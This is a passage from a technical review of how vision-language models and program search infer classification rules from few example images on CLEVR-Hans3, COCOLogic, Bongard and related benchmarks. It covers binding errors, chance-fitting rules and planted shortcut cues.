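Redundant facts, such as duplicates and unnecessary attributes, were the most common problem. Missing facts can do more damage, because a model can't infer a rule about size if it never records the sizes, and all three class rules in CLEVR-Hans3 involve size. In one example, the VLM got a cube's colour wrong and left out its size and material.

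Binding errors would mostly appear among the wrong facts, the least common type of error. Within that type, Peng and colleagues don't distinguish an attribute that belongs to another object from one that appears nowhere in the scene. If a model calls a red cylinder gray, it may have taken the colour from a nearby gray cube or misjudged the colour. The table therefore shows that the VLM described scenes poorly, but not how much of this was due to binding.

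The table also doesn't show the effect of crowding, since a task with five true facts doesn't necessarily have more objects in its images than a task with three. The error rates don't rise steadily with the number of facts, and the tasks with five facts had the fewest missing and redundant facts. Peng and colleagues say that errors increase significantly with the number of "subjects" in an image, which would agree with the results of Campbell and colleagues, but they give no figures to support this.

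CLEVR-style images come with scene records, so a proper test of whether VLMs mix up the attributes of different objects would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask a current VLM to list the objects in scenes of three to ten objects, compare each list with the record, and count how many of the wrong attributes belong to another object in the same scene. Some would match by chance, especially for size and material, so colour would give the clearest results.

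## How much of the failure comes from images unlike the training data?

Wüst and colleagues suggest that VLMs had so much trouble with CLEVR-Hans3 partly because its synthetic images, which usually contain 5 to 10 objects, are "likely more out-of-distribution" for these models. They did not test this and leave robustness to such images for future work. If they are right, the near-chance scores of the five open models may be a poor measure of their ability to infer rules, and training on more rendered scenes could raise those scores. However, the available evidence suggests that the rendered look of the images is a fairly small part of the problem. The number of objects and the kind of rule probably matter more.

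Without access to the models' training data, it is hard to check directly how unfamiliar the images are. CLEVR has been public since 2016, and *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the tests on which the best models reach 80% to 90%. Some of those models may have trained on CLEVR's own questions, but if so, its scenes are not out of distribution for them.

### Photographs are not always easier

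The main evidence for the claim is that the same five models did much better on COCOLogic's photographs. But Wüst and colleagues also tested them on three other sets of photographs, and the scores varied widely.

| Dataset | Images | What the rules concern | Example images per task | Scores of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOLogic | photographs | which kinds of object are present | 20 | 71.5–78.4% |
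| Bongard-HOI | photographs | what people do with objects, such as carrying a surfboard | 12 | 59.8–69.0% |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | photographs | everyday concepts, such as a lighthouse by the sea | 12 | 58.6–68.5% |
| Bongard-RWR | photographs | abstract properties, such as being triangular | 12 | 46.4–55.8% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | rendered scenes | attributes of two objects | 20 | 46.1–50.0% |

The most useful comparison is Bongard-RWR, a dataset based on Bongard problems, puzzles in which one group of simple drawings follows a rule and another group does not. *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) built it by asking a model to describe real-world versions of each drawn concept, downloading photographs that matched the descriptions, and using a model again to reject poor matches. The images are ordinary photographs, but the rules are as abstract as in the original puzzles.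 The five models scored near chance on these photographs too, so familiar-looking images are not enough for success.

COCOLogic's rules also make it easier, regardless of how its images look. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), which introduced the dataset, defines its ten classes by the kinds of object in the picture, without using colour, size or material. A model can often get most of the answers right with a single familiar word, even when the rule looks complicated.

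The class "Rural Animal Scene" requires a cow, horse or sheep and no person. COCOLogic keeps only photographs that fit exactly one of its ten rules, so a photograph from another class can show one of these animals only if it also shows a person. A model that writes the rule "farm animals" and omits the condition about people will accept every positive image and go wrong only on negatives that show such an animal with a person. Omitting that condition matters more in other classes. "Empty Seat" and "Occupied Interior" both require a couch or chair and differ only in whether a person is present, though VLMs recognise people easily.

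One word helps much less in CLEVR-Hans3. Class 3 requires a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, so a model might write "contains a blue object". If a negative scene has eight objects with random colours, the probability that at least one is blue is

1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66%.

The model would then wrongly accept about two thirds of such scenes. To do well, it has to combine the colour, size and shape of a single object. The setting doesn't help either, because all CLEVR scenes have the same plain ground. A photograph of a living room, by contrast, can be recognised from its overall appearance.

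The comparison with COCOLogic therefore changes the look of the images, the number of objects that matter and the type of rule at once. Researchers could separate these differences by swapping the rules, testing CLEVR scenes with a rule about kinds of object, such as "a cube or a sphere, but not both", and photographs with a rule about the size and colour of two objects.

### A system without CLEVR training

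Peng and colleagues provide another piece of evidence. They tested the logic-based system NEUMANN with and without pretraining its perception module on CLEVR.

| NEUMANN's perception module | Confounded validation images | Unconfounded test images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on CLEVR | 96.67% | 97.43% |
| Not pretrained | 67.41% | 68.15% |
| Difference (points) | 29.3 | 29.3 |

Without the pretraining, NEUMANN lost almost half of its above-chance accuracy on the test images. The loss was the same on both splits, which suggests that the system had become worse at recognising objects rather than more dependent on the planted cues.

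This shows that NEUMANN needs training on CLEVR scenes, but it's weak evidence about VLMs. NEUMANN's perception module, Slot Attention, can't recognise colours or shapes until it is trained, and skipping the CLEVR stage removes that training. A VLM has already learned about cubes, spheres and colours from a very large collection of captioned images, even if few of them look like CLEVR.

The corresponding experiment for a VLM would train it on descriptions of CLEVR scenes, without class labels, and then repeat the test with 20 example images. A large improvement would support the claim by Wüst and colleagues. But the training might not close the whole gap, because the five models scored much better with a program search, which shows that they already recognised much of what was in these scenes.

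### Rendered style and number of objects

*BYO-Eval* (2025), which describes a tool for building tests from rendered images such as chess and poker scenes, compares photographs with rendered images more directly. On a sample of 80 images, six of eight VLMs gave answers for real and synthetic pictures that had a correlation above 0.9. So rendering did not greatly change most of these models' answers. A high correlation doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, though. A model that counted chess pieces correctly in photographs but counted one too few in every rendered image would still have a perfect correlation.

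Ross, Bordes and colleagues found a clearer effect of image style. Their benchmark, Common-O, gives a model two images and a list of candidate objects, and the model must pick every object that appears in both images. About 45% of the examples use photographs and the rest use rendered scenes, with three to seven objects per scene in both groups. Models generally did worse on the rendered scenes.

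Besides differing in style, the rendered scenes had more varied backgrounds, such as green marble, and some oddly sized objects, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. Ross, Bordes and colleagues think that these features, or a more general difference from the models' training data, may explain the lower scores. CLEVR has only one kind of background, so varied backgrounds aren't a difficulty there.

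The number of objects seems to matter much more. A second set, Common-O Complex, uses the same rendering engine but puts 8 to 16 objects in each scene. GPT-4o had the best score on the main set, 35%, but no model scored above about 1% on the complex set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the five models in the CLEVR-Hans3 test, scored 0.1%.

The scoring exaggerates this drop, because an answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right. A model that judged each candidate correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get a list of six completely right in 53% of cases and a list of 16 in 19%, which is still far from zero. In the complex scenes, the models also more often reported objects that weren't in both images, so these scenes were in fact harder for them.

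Common-O has no photographs with 8 to 16 objects, so it can't show whether crowding does as much damage in photographs as in rendered scenes. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) separates the effects of object count and appearance in a simpler task, counting flat shapes. It starts with black circles on a white background and varies how many there are. It also changes one visual property at a time, such as the texture of the objects or the background, while keeping every object in place. CLEVR-Hans would allow a similar test, since a program could render the same scene record in several styles and add or remove objects that don't affect the class.

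*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles and tested them on a style that was either entirely new or had appeared in training only with other classes. Models trained on more styles did better in both cases. Accuracy was sometimes lower when the model had seen the style with other classes than when the style was entirely new. Seeing some CLEVR images in pretraining may therefore not prepare a model for every task that uses them.

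### Learning from examples in synthetic images

A VLM might recognise synthetic images well and still be unable to learn a rule from them. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested this kind of learning in 11 open VLMs. Each task had four classes, so chance accuracy was 25%. One task used computer-generated pictures, each showing one geometric shape of random colour, size and position. The others used pictures of clothing and photographs from CIFAR, a standard collection of small natural images.

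The prompt contained labelled examples followed by a new image. In one condition the labels were ordinary names, which a model may know without any examples. In another they were arbitrary words such as "blorp", so the model could learn which word belonged to which class only from the prompt. These are the results for two of the models, with no examples and with the largest number of examples in the main comparison (8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 16 for Qwen2-VL-2B).

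| Model | Images | Ordinary labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | shapes | 100% → 100% | 48% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CIFAR | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | clothing | 92% → 97% | 16% → 83% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | shapes | 100% → 44% | 24% → 36% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | CIFAR | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | clothing | 88% → 35% | 34% → 21% |

(The 48% without examples is probably luck. A model that uses each arbitrary word for one particular shape can match some of the correct pairs by chance.)

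Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned the labels for the synthetic shapes perfectly, and did better on them than on the photographs. So it can learn from examples in a prompt even when the images are synthetic. But the shapes task involves only one attribute of one object and doesn't require the model to write down a rule. Any of these differences could explain why the model scored near chance on CLEVR-Hans3.

Qwen2-VL-2B, by contrast, could name the classes without help, but became much less accurate when the prompt included correctly labelled examples. Rostami calls this "in-context collapse". On CIFAR, it affected eight of the 11 models to different degrees, as well as a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ordinary labels, Claude's accuracy fell from 88% to 12%, then partly recovered as the number of examples grew. Because the collapse also happened with natural photographs, a drop in accuracy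 after adding examples doesn't by itself show that the images are unfamiliar.

Rostami also tried to fix the problem by training a small set of extra weights on a single synthetic task with arbitrary labels, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With 16 examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from chance to 71% on CIFAR and 60% on the clothing pictures, neither of which was part of the training. The extra weights worked in the connection between the image and language networks and in the early and middle layers of the language model, but not in its late layers. Because a skill learned on synthetic images carried over to photographs, the result suggests that the model's problem had more to do with using examples than with recognising a particular style of image.

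### Familiar and unfamiliar combinations

An image can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar things in an unusual way. CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset of animal photographs, groups the images of each animal by background, such as polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. CLIP models recognised the animals less reliably against the less common backgrounds, even though all the images were photographs. The models had learned to associate animals with backgrounds in pretraining, much as the classifiers in earlier sections learned to rely on a gray cube.

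CLEVR has no typical backgrounds, but it contains unusual combinations of attributes. Its attributes are independent, so a purple metal cylinder is as common as a red rubber ball. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP models can match attributes to objects in unseen combinations. They used synthetic data in which all, some or none of the combinations had appeared in training. Accuracy fell at each step from all to none for all nine versions of CLIP that they tested. This difficulty adds to the binding failures described in the previous section, which also affect familiar combinations.

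Peng, Uselis and colleagues then examined tests that use real images. In one of them, ARO VG-A, a model has to choose between a correct caption and one with two attributes swapped, such as "a green lawn and a brown dog" and "a brown lawn and a green dog". The correct captions shared combinations with COCO, which stands in for the models' training data, in 79.8% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the swapped captions. A model can therefore get many answers right by choosing the more familiar caption, without checking which colour belongs to which object. When they kept only the examples without this imbalance, the ranking of the models changed.

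This shortcut works on many photographs but not on CLEVR scenes, where neither version of a caption is more typical. Models may therefore score lower on CLEVR partly because they lose a cue that makes them look better at binding than they are. If so, the CLEVR score is the more accurate measure of their binding ability.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) looked for the cause inside CLIP and found that the vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of two vectors, one for each object. On CLEVR scenes, such sums accounted for about 80% of the variation between images. When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, the result matched the scene with the first object replaced by the second. CLIP's image network therefore retains a lot of information about whole objects in rendered scenes.

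CLIP has trouble with new kinds of object because it doesn't use one simple rule to build their vectors. It combines "red" and "cube" differently from "blue" and "sphere", so in effect it has to memorise each kind of object. Its image and text networks can produce matching vectors for objects they have memorised, but they share no rule for new ones.

Uselis and colleagues also trained their own models from scratch on synthetic scenes with two objects. When the training data covered enough combinations, the models could match unseen objects to their descriptions. They had learned to combine attributes by something closer to multiplication than addition. This helps because plain sums of attributes, as in the previous section, can't tell a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. Let r, b, c and s be numbers that stand for red, blue, cube and sphere. Multiplying the attributes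 of each object before adding gives rc + bs for the first scene and bc + rs for the second, and the difference between them is

(r − b)(c − s),

which is zero only if the two colours or the two shapes have the same number.

This result also weakens Kang and colleagues' argument that models with one vector per image can't both recognise attributes and bind them, because Uselis and colleagues built models that do both, at least in simple scenes. The result suggests that the range of combinations in the training data matters, and that synthetic images can teach binding if they cover enough combinations. However, all this evidence comes from CLIP-style models, and the VLMs in the CLEVR-Hans3 test may depend less on having seen a particular combination before.

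### What more exposure can repair

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) shows what happens when a model has been trained on a style of image, but one property is missing from some of the training data. Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford trained models to answer questions about CLEVR-style scenes, describe them and generate new ones. In each experiment they removed one property, such as the colour yellow or the sphere shape, from the questions and descriptions, but kept it in the data for generating images.

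The models then failed on questions about the missing colour or shape. Although they had learned to draw it, they did no better than models that had never encountered it. Familiarity with everything else about the scenes, including their style, did not make up for the lack of practice with the property itself. The researchers repeated the experiment with the number of objects, leaving out scenes with four or more. Learning to draw such scenes helped the models answer questions about them only slightly.

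Further training restored much of the lost accuracy. The researchers trained the models for 2,000 more steps on data that included the missing colour or shape, and tested them every 200 steps. Models that had already learned to draw that colour or shape recovered faster than those that had never seen it, and their average accuracy over this period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher.

These experiments used fairly small models and did not test whether they could infer rules from examples. The VLMs in the CLEVR-Hans3 test were certainly trained on images of yellow objects and spheres, so their training data is unlikely to have gaps as complete as these. They were probably trained on far fewer descriptions that give the size and material of every object in a scene, because ordinary captions rarely do so. Training on full descriptions of rendered scenes could help a model describe them this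 way, but it would still have to identify which of the many attributes belong in the rule.

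## Why do models settle on accidental rules when shown only a few examples?

A full description of a CLEVR scene with ten objects and four attributes per object has 40 entries, but class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3 depends on only four of them: the size and shape of a cube and of a cylinder. When a model sees only 20 labelled scenes, some combination of the other entries may match the labels by chance. A program search, which tries many combinations of simple tests, chose a rule based on such a coincidence on CLEVR-Hans3. The VLMs' problem was more basic, as they could make little use of the descriptions they had written.

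### The same descriptions, with and without a search

To find out how much the search contributes, Wüst and colleagues removed it. In their full system, a VLM lists the objects in each image with their properties, and the search looks for the rule that best fits the 20 labelled lists. In the reduced version, the VLM received the lists instead of the images, wrote a rule itself, and applied it to lists for the query images. These are the scores on CLEVR-Hans3, where chance is 50%:

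| Model | VLM finds the rule from the lists | Program search finds the rule |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 46.1% | 74.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 52.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 56.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | 50.0% | 66.1% |

(The 50.0% for Qwen3-VL comes from a single run, in which the model often failed to finish its answer. The other scores are averages of three runs.)

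The VLMs did about as badly with the lists as with the images. Even the 56.1% is less than two standard errors above chance. The lists were text and contained enough information for a much better score, so neither poor vision nor the difficulty of handling 20 pictures in one prompt can fully explain the VLMs' failure.

Poor vision may still have contributed. The search also fell well short of 100%, partly because the lists often left out the objects' sizes. Errors in the lists may hurt a VLM more than a search, because the prompt asked the VLM for a rule without exceptions, whereas the search takes the rule with the fewest exceptions.

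The experiment also doesn't separate finding a rule from applying it, because the VLM did both. Lists are not always an easier format for a VLM than images. On COCOLogic, which uses photographs, Kimi-VL's score fell from 77.9% with images to 62.2% with lists.

### Separating vision from inference

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) separates these steps more cleanly. Its title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: if someone says an unknown word in front of a rabbit, it could mean the rabbit, a part of it, or something else in the scene. The test uses generated pictures of animals that combine one of eight body shapes with one of five surface textures and one of five patterns, such as a horse with snake scales and tiger stripes. In each task, the model saw one positive image and up to five negatives, and one attribute of the positive image defined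 the class.

They ran the same tasks with different parts of the work done for the model. In each condition below, they told the model in the prompt that either shape, texture or pattern decided the class. The last column includes the true attributes of the query image.

| Model | Images | Model's own written attributes | Own attributes, rule found by a solver | True attributes | True rule supplied |
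|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 51.5% | 55.9% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.9% | 71.4% | 82.8% | 77.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.1% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 84.9% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 52.2% | 53.9% | 65.0% | 82.4% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.7% | 68.1% | 71.8% | 95.9% | 100% |

Of the 16 open models tested, 15 scored at least 97% at applying the rule when they were given it along with a written description of the query image. This makes it less likely that the VLMs in the CLEVR-Hans3 experiment found good rules and then misapplied them to the lists, although those lists were longer and less reliable than the descriptions.

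The main weakness varied between models, so "reasoning failure" doesn't describe all VLMs. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B stayed near chance even with perfect descriptions, but a simple solver scored 81.1% using the model's own readings of the images. This resembles the CLEVR-Hans3 result. InternVL3.5-38B inferred rules well from correct text but lost most of its accuracy by misreading textures and patterns.

The strongest models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, did much better, scoring 88.6% and 90.4% on the images. When the prompt gave only the labelled images, without mentioning a rule or the three kinds of attribute, their scores fell to 71.4% and 74.8%. Ogata and colleagues take this drop as a sign that even these models struggle to work out which rules to consider.

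However, part of the drop may be reasonable caution. If the positive image is a woolly horse and the negative is a woolly pig, "horse" and "woolly horse" both fit. The two rules disagree about a scaly horse, and a model given the shorter prompt isn't told that only one attribute matters. Ogata and colleagues checked this on six open models and found that for two of the larger ones, naming the kinds of attribute helped even when combinations were still allowed. They did not run this check on GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 4 Argon.

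### Red objects and gold cylinders

The accidental rule on CLEVR-Hans3 came from the task for class 2, where positive scenes contain a small metal cube and a small metal sphere. Wüst and colleagues report that the rule "red object XOR not gold metallic cylinder" was correct for 19 of the 20 example images. XOR means that exactly one of the two parts is true, so a scene fits the rule if it contains both a red object and a gold metal cylinder, or neither. CLEVR has no colour called gold, so the cylinders were probably yellow with a metal finish.

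This cue is accidental, unlike the metal sphere in the same class, which was planted. Red objects and cylinders have no connection to class 2, so a rule based on them should do no better than guessing on new images.

Wüst and colleagues attribute the shortcut to Qwen3-VL, but the program search found it in that model's descriptions, so it isn't an example of a VLM choosing a coincidental rule when prompted directly. A directly prompted VLM can make a cruder mistake and write a rule that contradicts its examples. In one task with photographs, the intended rule required both candles and a birthday cake, but the VLM wrote "contains candle or candles", which also fitted one of the negative images.

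The right rule fits all 20 images, but the search preferred a coincidence because it tests rules only against descriptions of the images, which can contain errors. If each description independently has a 10% chance of an error that makes the right rule fail, that rule fits 18 or fewer of the 20 descriptions in about 61% of cases, and an accidental rule that fits 19 scores higher.

### How many rules can fit by chance?

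A rough count shows why a search through CLEVR descriptions is likely to find such coincidences. A description of one object can specify or omit each attribute. There are three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials, so the number of descriptions that specify at least one attribute is

(3 + 1) × (8 + 1) × (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) − 1 = 323.

These include "red object", "metal cylinder" and "small gray rubber cube". They form 323 × 322 / 2 = 52,003 pairs. Suppose that each pair makes one rule, and that the rule's answer for each image matches the label with the probability of a coin toss. The probability that it matches at least 19 of 20 labels is

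(20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 1 in 50,000.

So about one of the 52,003 pairs would fit at least 19 of the examples by luck. The expected number that would fit all of them is 0.05.

This is an idealisation. Real descriptions overlap, since every red cube is also a red object, so their results are not independent. Many are also too specific to be useful. Most scenes contain no "small gray rubber cube", for example, and a rule that rejects every image classifies only ten of the 20 correctly.

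But the count also leaves out many rules, and a search that allows more complicated rules has more coincidences to reject. Two descriptions can be joined by "and", "or" or XOR, with or without "not", which gives ten different rules that depend on both. There are also about 5.6 million ways to choose three descriptions. If each gave just one rule that behaved like a coin toss, about 111 of those rules would fit at least 19 examples.

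Crowded scenes match more of the descriptions that could serve as accidental rules. A random object has a 1/48 chance of being a yellow metal cylinder, the same as its chance of being a large gray cube. At least one yellow metal cylinder therefore appears in about 6% of scenes with three objects and 19% of scenes with ten. In a set of 20 examples, that is about one image if the scenes have three objects and four if they have ten. Of all 323 descriptions, an average of about 39 apply to a three-object scene and 94 to a ten-object scene.

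Adding even an uncommon object to a rule can correct some of the rule's errors. Suppose "contains no red object" gives the right answer for 15 of the 20 images, and a gold metal cylinder happens to appear in four of the five exceptions and in none of the other images. Joining the two descriptions with XOR reverses those four wrong answers, so the new rule fits 19 images.

### Choosing between rules that fit

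When several rules fit the examples equally well, the examples can't determine which one a model uses. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave language models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, such as whether a review is positive and what it is about. It then tested the models on texts where the two features predicted different labels. Changes to the prompt could often steer a model towards one feature, but they worked less well when the model strongly preferred the other.

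The way a program or researcher writes down a scene can also create new coincidences. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models 480 puzzles about coloured grids and asked for both the solution and the rule. The text version represented colours with arbitrary numbers from 0 to 9. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, using the colour numbers to break ties, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

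In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the least frequent numbers and returned the second smallest of them, which happened to be correct. Beger and colleagues point out that such a rule fits the demonstrations but misses the idea the puzzle was meant to test, and a correct answer can hide this. They found that the best models' rules captured the intended ideas considerably less often than human rules did, even though OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles as text and people solved 73% as pictures.

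The wording of a question may also give models a shortcut. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked 15 open VLMs multiple-choice questions about diagrams from Wikipedia, then repeated some questions with a blank image. With four options, guessing should give 25%, but the models scored higher than that on the blank images, and some came close to their normal accuracy. Chi and colleagues estimate the effect at about 15% and call it the "Clever-Hans shortcut", though it has no connection to the planted cues in CLEVR-Hans.

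This kind of shortcut would not help much in the CLEVR-Hans3 test, where the question is the same for every query image in a task.

### More examples

Coincidences quickly become rare as the number of examples grows. With 40 examples instead of 20, the expected number of coin-toss pairs that match at least 95% of the labels falls from about one to 0.00004. With 100 examples, the expected number that match even 80% of the labels is about 0.00003.

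Wüst and colleagues increased the number of examples from 20 to 100 on CLEVR-Hans3 and on the photographs of COCOLogic and Bongard-HOI, and averaged the results over the five open VLMs. Program search improved with more examples, while direct prompting stayed about the same or got worse.

The rule for "carrying a surfboard" improved with more examples. With few examples, the search using InternVL3-8B's descriptions found a rule about people "holding" or "walking" that didn't mention a surfboard. With 100 examples, the rule required someone to be holding a surfboard or walking with one. The early rule was less arbitrary than the one about red objects and gold cylinders, since people do hold a surfboard to carry it, but it would also accept someone holding an umbrella.

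Wüst and colleagues suggest that direct prompting doesn't benefit from more images because the VLM has to process them all together, so each one probably gets less attention and the rule becomes too general. Their example is a rule that covers both carrying a surfboard and surfing on it, but it comes from a prompt with only 20 images, so it doesn't show that adding images caused the problem. Another possible explanation is the in-context collapse Rostami found, where labelled examples made some VLMs less accurate.

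More examples remove only the cues that fit by chance. A planted cue such as the gray cube survives any number of confounded images.

### Negatives that almost fit

Choosing better negatives can help more than adding extra ones. Suppose each negative image for class 2 were a copy of a positive image with only the small metal cube made large. A rule about red objects and gold cylinders would give the same answer for both images, so it would get one of them wrong. With ten such pairs, it would fit exactly ten of the 20 examples, as would any other rule that ignores the cube, however complicated.

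Ogata and colleagues tested a version of this idea. In some tasks, each negative differed from the positive image only in the attribute that defined the class, so one negative was enough to rule out both other attributes. In others, each negative ruled out only one attribute, so the model had to combine two negatives. Gemma 4 31B scored 71.1% with the closely matched negatives and 62.1% with the other kind. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon each did almost equally well with both.

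The difference was larger when the models received the true attributes as text. Gemma 4 31B then scored 95.4% with matched negatives and 71.7% with the others, although a solver got every answer right in both cases. This gap arose because the model had trouble combining what different negatives ruled out, not because it misread images. A task with ten negative CLEVR scenes requires much more of this combining.

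Breaking the task into steps also helped. Ogata and colleagues had a VLM propose up to five rules, then check each rule against each example in a separate prompt and keep the rule with the fewest errors. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 55.1% to 69.3%, even though the model wasn't told which attributes mattered. Asking the model to reason through similar steps in a single answer raised the score only to 59.5%.

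### Near misses in photographs

When a model classifies photographs, testing it on negatives that almost satisfy the intended rule can reveal that it learned an accidental one, even when its ordinary accuracy is high. In the original COCOLogic, for example, a bowl was enough to predict the class "Unlikely Breakfast Guests". In *COCOLogic-V2*, Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) therefore built a new version with ten rules and labelled the negatives that nearly satisfy each one.

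Each rule was written as a list of the separate ways to satisfy it, and one condition was changed at a time. For instance, the rule "Double Serving" requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza. A photograph with a bottle and a cup but no pizza is positive. Removing the cup or adding a pizza gives a near-boundary negative. A photograph with none of the three is a far-from-boundary negative, which a model can reject without knowing the rule.

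Steinmann and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on 25,000 photographs. Those that had to recognise the objects themselves had balanced accuracies between 82% and 92%, but they classified only 27% to 49% of the near-boundary negatives correctly. They had mostly learned to detect whether relevant objects were present. The training set included near-boundary negatives, often hundreds of each type, but they were mixed with many easier images and did not prevent this shortcut.

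A small neural network given the true object labels got 94% of the near-boundary negatives right. A linear classifier given the same labels got only 44%, because adding up separate scores for each object can't express rules such as "exactly two". Some of the failures may therefore come from the form of the classifier.

Steinmann and colleagues also made a smaller version for learning from a prompt, with eight positive and 16 negative examples per rule. Most of the negative examples narrowly fail the rule. The test has 20 positive and 20 negative images.

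| Method | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on positive images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.5% | 65.9% |
| Program search, Gemma 4 31B's descriptions | 72.3% | 66.1% |
| Program search, true object labels | 89.2% | 88.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 correctly classified 74.3% and 80.5% of the near-boundary negatives, and both were less accurate on positives. The classifiers trained on the large set accepted too many near misses, whereas these two VLMs more often rejected images that satisfied the rule. The VLMs' rules may have been too narrow, covering only some of the ways to satisfy a condition. The VLMs sometimes found the exact rule, as Claude did for a traffic light with a bicycle, bus or train, but for "Double Serving" it described a related pattern without the exact count.

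These results don't show how much the near-boundary examples helped, because Steinmann and colleagues did not repeat the test with easier negatives. Near-boundary negatives also can't remove every accidental rule. CLEVR-Hans3 already has many near-boundary negatives by this definition. If a negative scene for class 1 has five random objects besides those its own class requires, and the program rejects scenes that fit class 1, about 80% of such scenes contain a large cube or a large cylinder but not both. But the other objects in the scene change too, so coincidences involving them can remain. The photographs have the same weakness. For "Surf Trip", which requires equal numbers of people and surfboards, Steinmann and colleagues warn that a model could still rely on the presence of water.

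## What improves when the model describes the scene and a program finds the rule?

The five open VLMs that scored at chance on CLEVR-Hans3 reached 66% to 86% when they only described the scenes and a program search found the rule. Wüst and colleagues call this method Vision-Language Programs (VLP). It needs no extra training, and a person can read and edit the rules. A similar system, ILP-CoT, also did well on images where the planted cues no longer hold. Both systems are much better at finding a rule that fits the examples. But a planted cue can fit the examples as well as the intended rule does, so program search alone does not protect against the shortcut.

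### From 20 images to a program

In the class 1 task, every positive scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always gray in the confounded split. VLP first shows the VLM all 20 example images and asks for ten kinds of object, such as "cube", and then for ten properties, such as "gray" or "large". The prompts do not indicate which images are positive, so the VLM only supplies a vocabulary at this stage.

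Ten properties are slightly too few to cover CLEVR's eight colours, two sizes and two materials. Even if the list contains no synonyms, it has to omit at least two of these 12.

The VLM then describes each image in a separate prompt, using only words from the two lists. A description might look like this:

[[cube, gray, large], [cylinder, red, large], [sphere, blue]]

Each inner list describes one object, so the description records which attributes occur in the same object. On CLEVR-Hans3, a program could parse at least 99% of each model's descriptions, so formatting was not a problem.

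Next, VLP builds a grammar that defines every program the search may consider. The grammar starts with an empty slot for a statement that is true or false. One option is to fill the slot with "and", which creates two new slots of the same kind. Another is to fill it with a test, such as whether the description contains a certain object with a certain property. In this grammar, the intended rule for class 1 is

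and(exists_object_with_property(objects, cube, large), exists_object_with_property(objects, cylinder, large)).

Another test checks for one object with two properties, such as a small metal cube or a large blue sphere. The grammar can therefore express the rules for all three classes.

The search runs for up to ten seconds, trying the highest-weighted options for the slots first. It runs each complete program on the stored descriptions and counts how many of the 20 labels the program gets right. It keeps the most accurate program, using the weights to break ties. The VLM then describes each query image with the same vocabulary, and the chosen program classifies the image from that description. Errors can come only from a wrong rule or a wrong description, whereas a directly prompted VLM can also misapply its own rule.

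Wüst and colleagues varied the search time limit in a single run and found that VLP did well with very short searches and tended to overfit with longer ones. A longer search reaches more complicated programs, and a complicated program that matches all 20 labels by luck will score higher than a simple one that matches 19.

### How the weights treat a planted cue

The weight of a word *e* from the vocabulary is

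w(e) = (n_pos / N_pos) × n_pos / (n_pos + n_neg),

where n_pos and n_neg are the numbers of positive and negative examples in which the word occurs, and N_pos is the total number of positive examples. The first factor is high for words that occur in most positives. The second is high for words that occur in few negatives. A word that occurs in no positive example gets a weight of 0.01.

Nothing in the formula distinguishes a planted cue from part of the intended rule. Suppose that each scene in the class 1 task has seven objects and that the VLM describes all of them correctly. The counts would typically be close to these:

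| Word | Positive examples (of 10) | Negative examples (of 10) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| cube | 10 | 9 | 0.53 |
| cylinder | 10 | 9 | 0.53 |
| large | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| red | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |

"Gray" gets the highest weight, although it is the only one of the first four words that isn't part of the rule. The shapes and sizes are less distinctive because almost every CLEVR scene contains a cube, a cylinder and something large.

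A program's weight is the product of its parts' weights. The words in "a large cube and a large cylinder" contribute 0.53 × 0.50 × 0.53 × 0.50, or about 0.07. Those in "a large gray cube" contribute 0.53 × 0.50 × 0.67, or about 0.18. If both programs fit all 20 examples, VLP will choose the second, which is the shortcut.

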